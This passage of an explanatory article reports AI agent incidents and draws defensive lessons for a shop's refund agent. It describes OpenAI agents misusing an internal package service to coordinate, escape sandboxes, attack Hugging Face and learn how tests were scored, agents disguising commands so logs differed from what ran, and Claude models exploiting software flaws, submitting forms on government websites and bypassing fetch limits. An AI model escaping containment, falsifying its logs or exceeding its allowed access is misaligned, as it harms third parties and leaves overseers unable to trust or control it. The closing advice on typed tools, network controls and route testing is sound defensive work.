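In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents misused the service to communicate with one another and to get out of the sandboxes. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

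METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The disguises were all small in scale, but they show that even a complete log of commands can be wrong if the agent can interfere with the software that produces it.

The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. In a later test, ChatGPT's harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a refund agent would try to escape, but much stronger evidence that one approved internal service can open a route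 to the whole internet.

OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that one compromised service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An internal team had noticed early signs in May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July didn't know the signs were significant.

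Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of less severe cases involving Claude: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

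IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. A list of approved hosts wouldn't have prevented this if the police website was on it, because reading a page and submitting a form use the same host.

Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. After earlier cybersecurity incidents, the company had already deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks such an attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The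 company also found sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Closing the gaps

The most reliable remedy for commands with hidden effects is to replace the agent's shell with typed tools, which have a fixed purpose and defined arguments. The shop's agent needs a shell only to prepare reports. A tool such as `prepare_weekly_report(week)` would do the same job with code that the agent can't edit, and the gateway could check its only argument. The shop should avoid adding an argument for custom queries or templates, because free-form code could again hide effects from the gateway.

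This change is harder for a coding agent, since running arbitrary programs is much of its work. It needs a sandbox, and perhaps a monitor like Tether or KAIROS if the sandbox has to allow some uploads. File restrictions matter too, because a shell could delete the order archive even with typed tools for refunds and a closed network.

To close other network routes, the shop can use a runtime like Brooker's, which lets traffic out only to the gateway. The block has to cover internal services as well as the internet. If the agent needs a package server, that server should have no internet connection and offer only packages the shop has approved.

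The payment key should exist only in the gateway, so the shop has to remove old keys from configuration files. It also has to keep the agent out of any browser where an employee is signed in. bengreenberg goes further and recommends that the service behind all the routes make the decision itself. If the payment service can't enforce the refund limits, it could at least accept requests only from the gateway's identity.

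The shop can test these measures by trying a small refund from the agent's environment through every route in the table above. Only the request through the gateway should succeed. The shop should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, since a browser or code interpreter added for another purpose could open a new route to the payment service.
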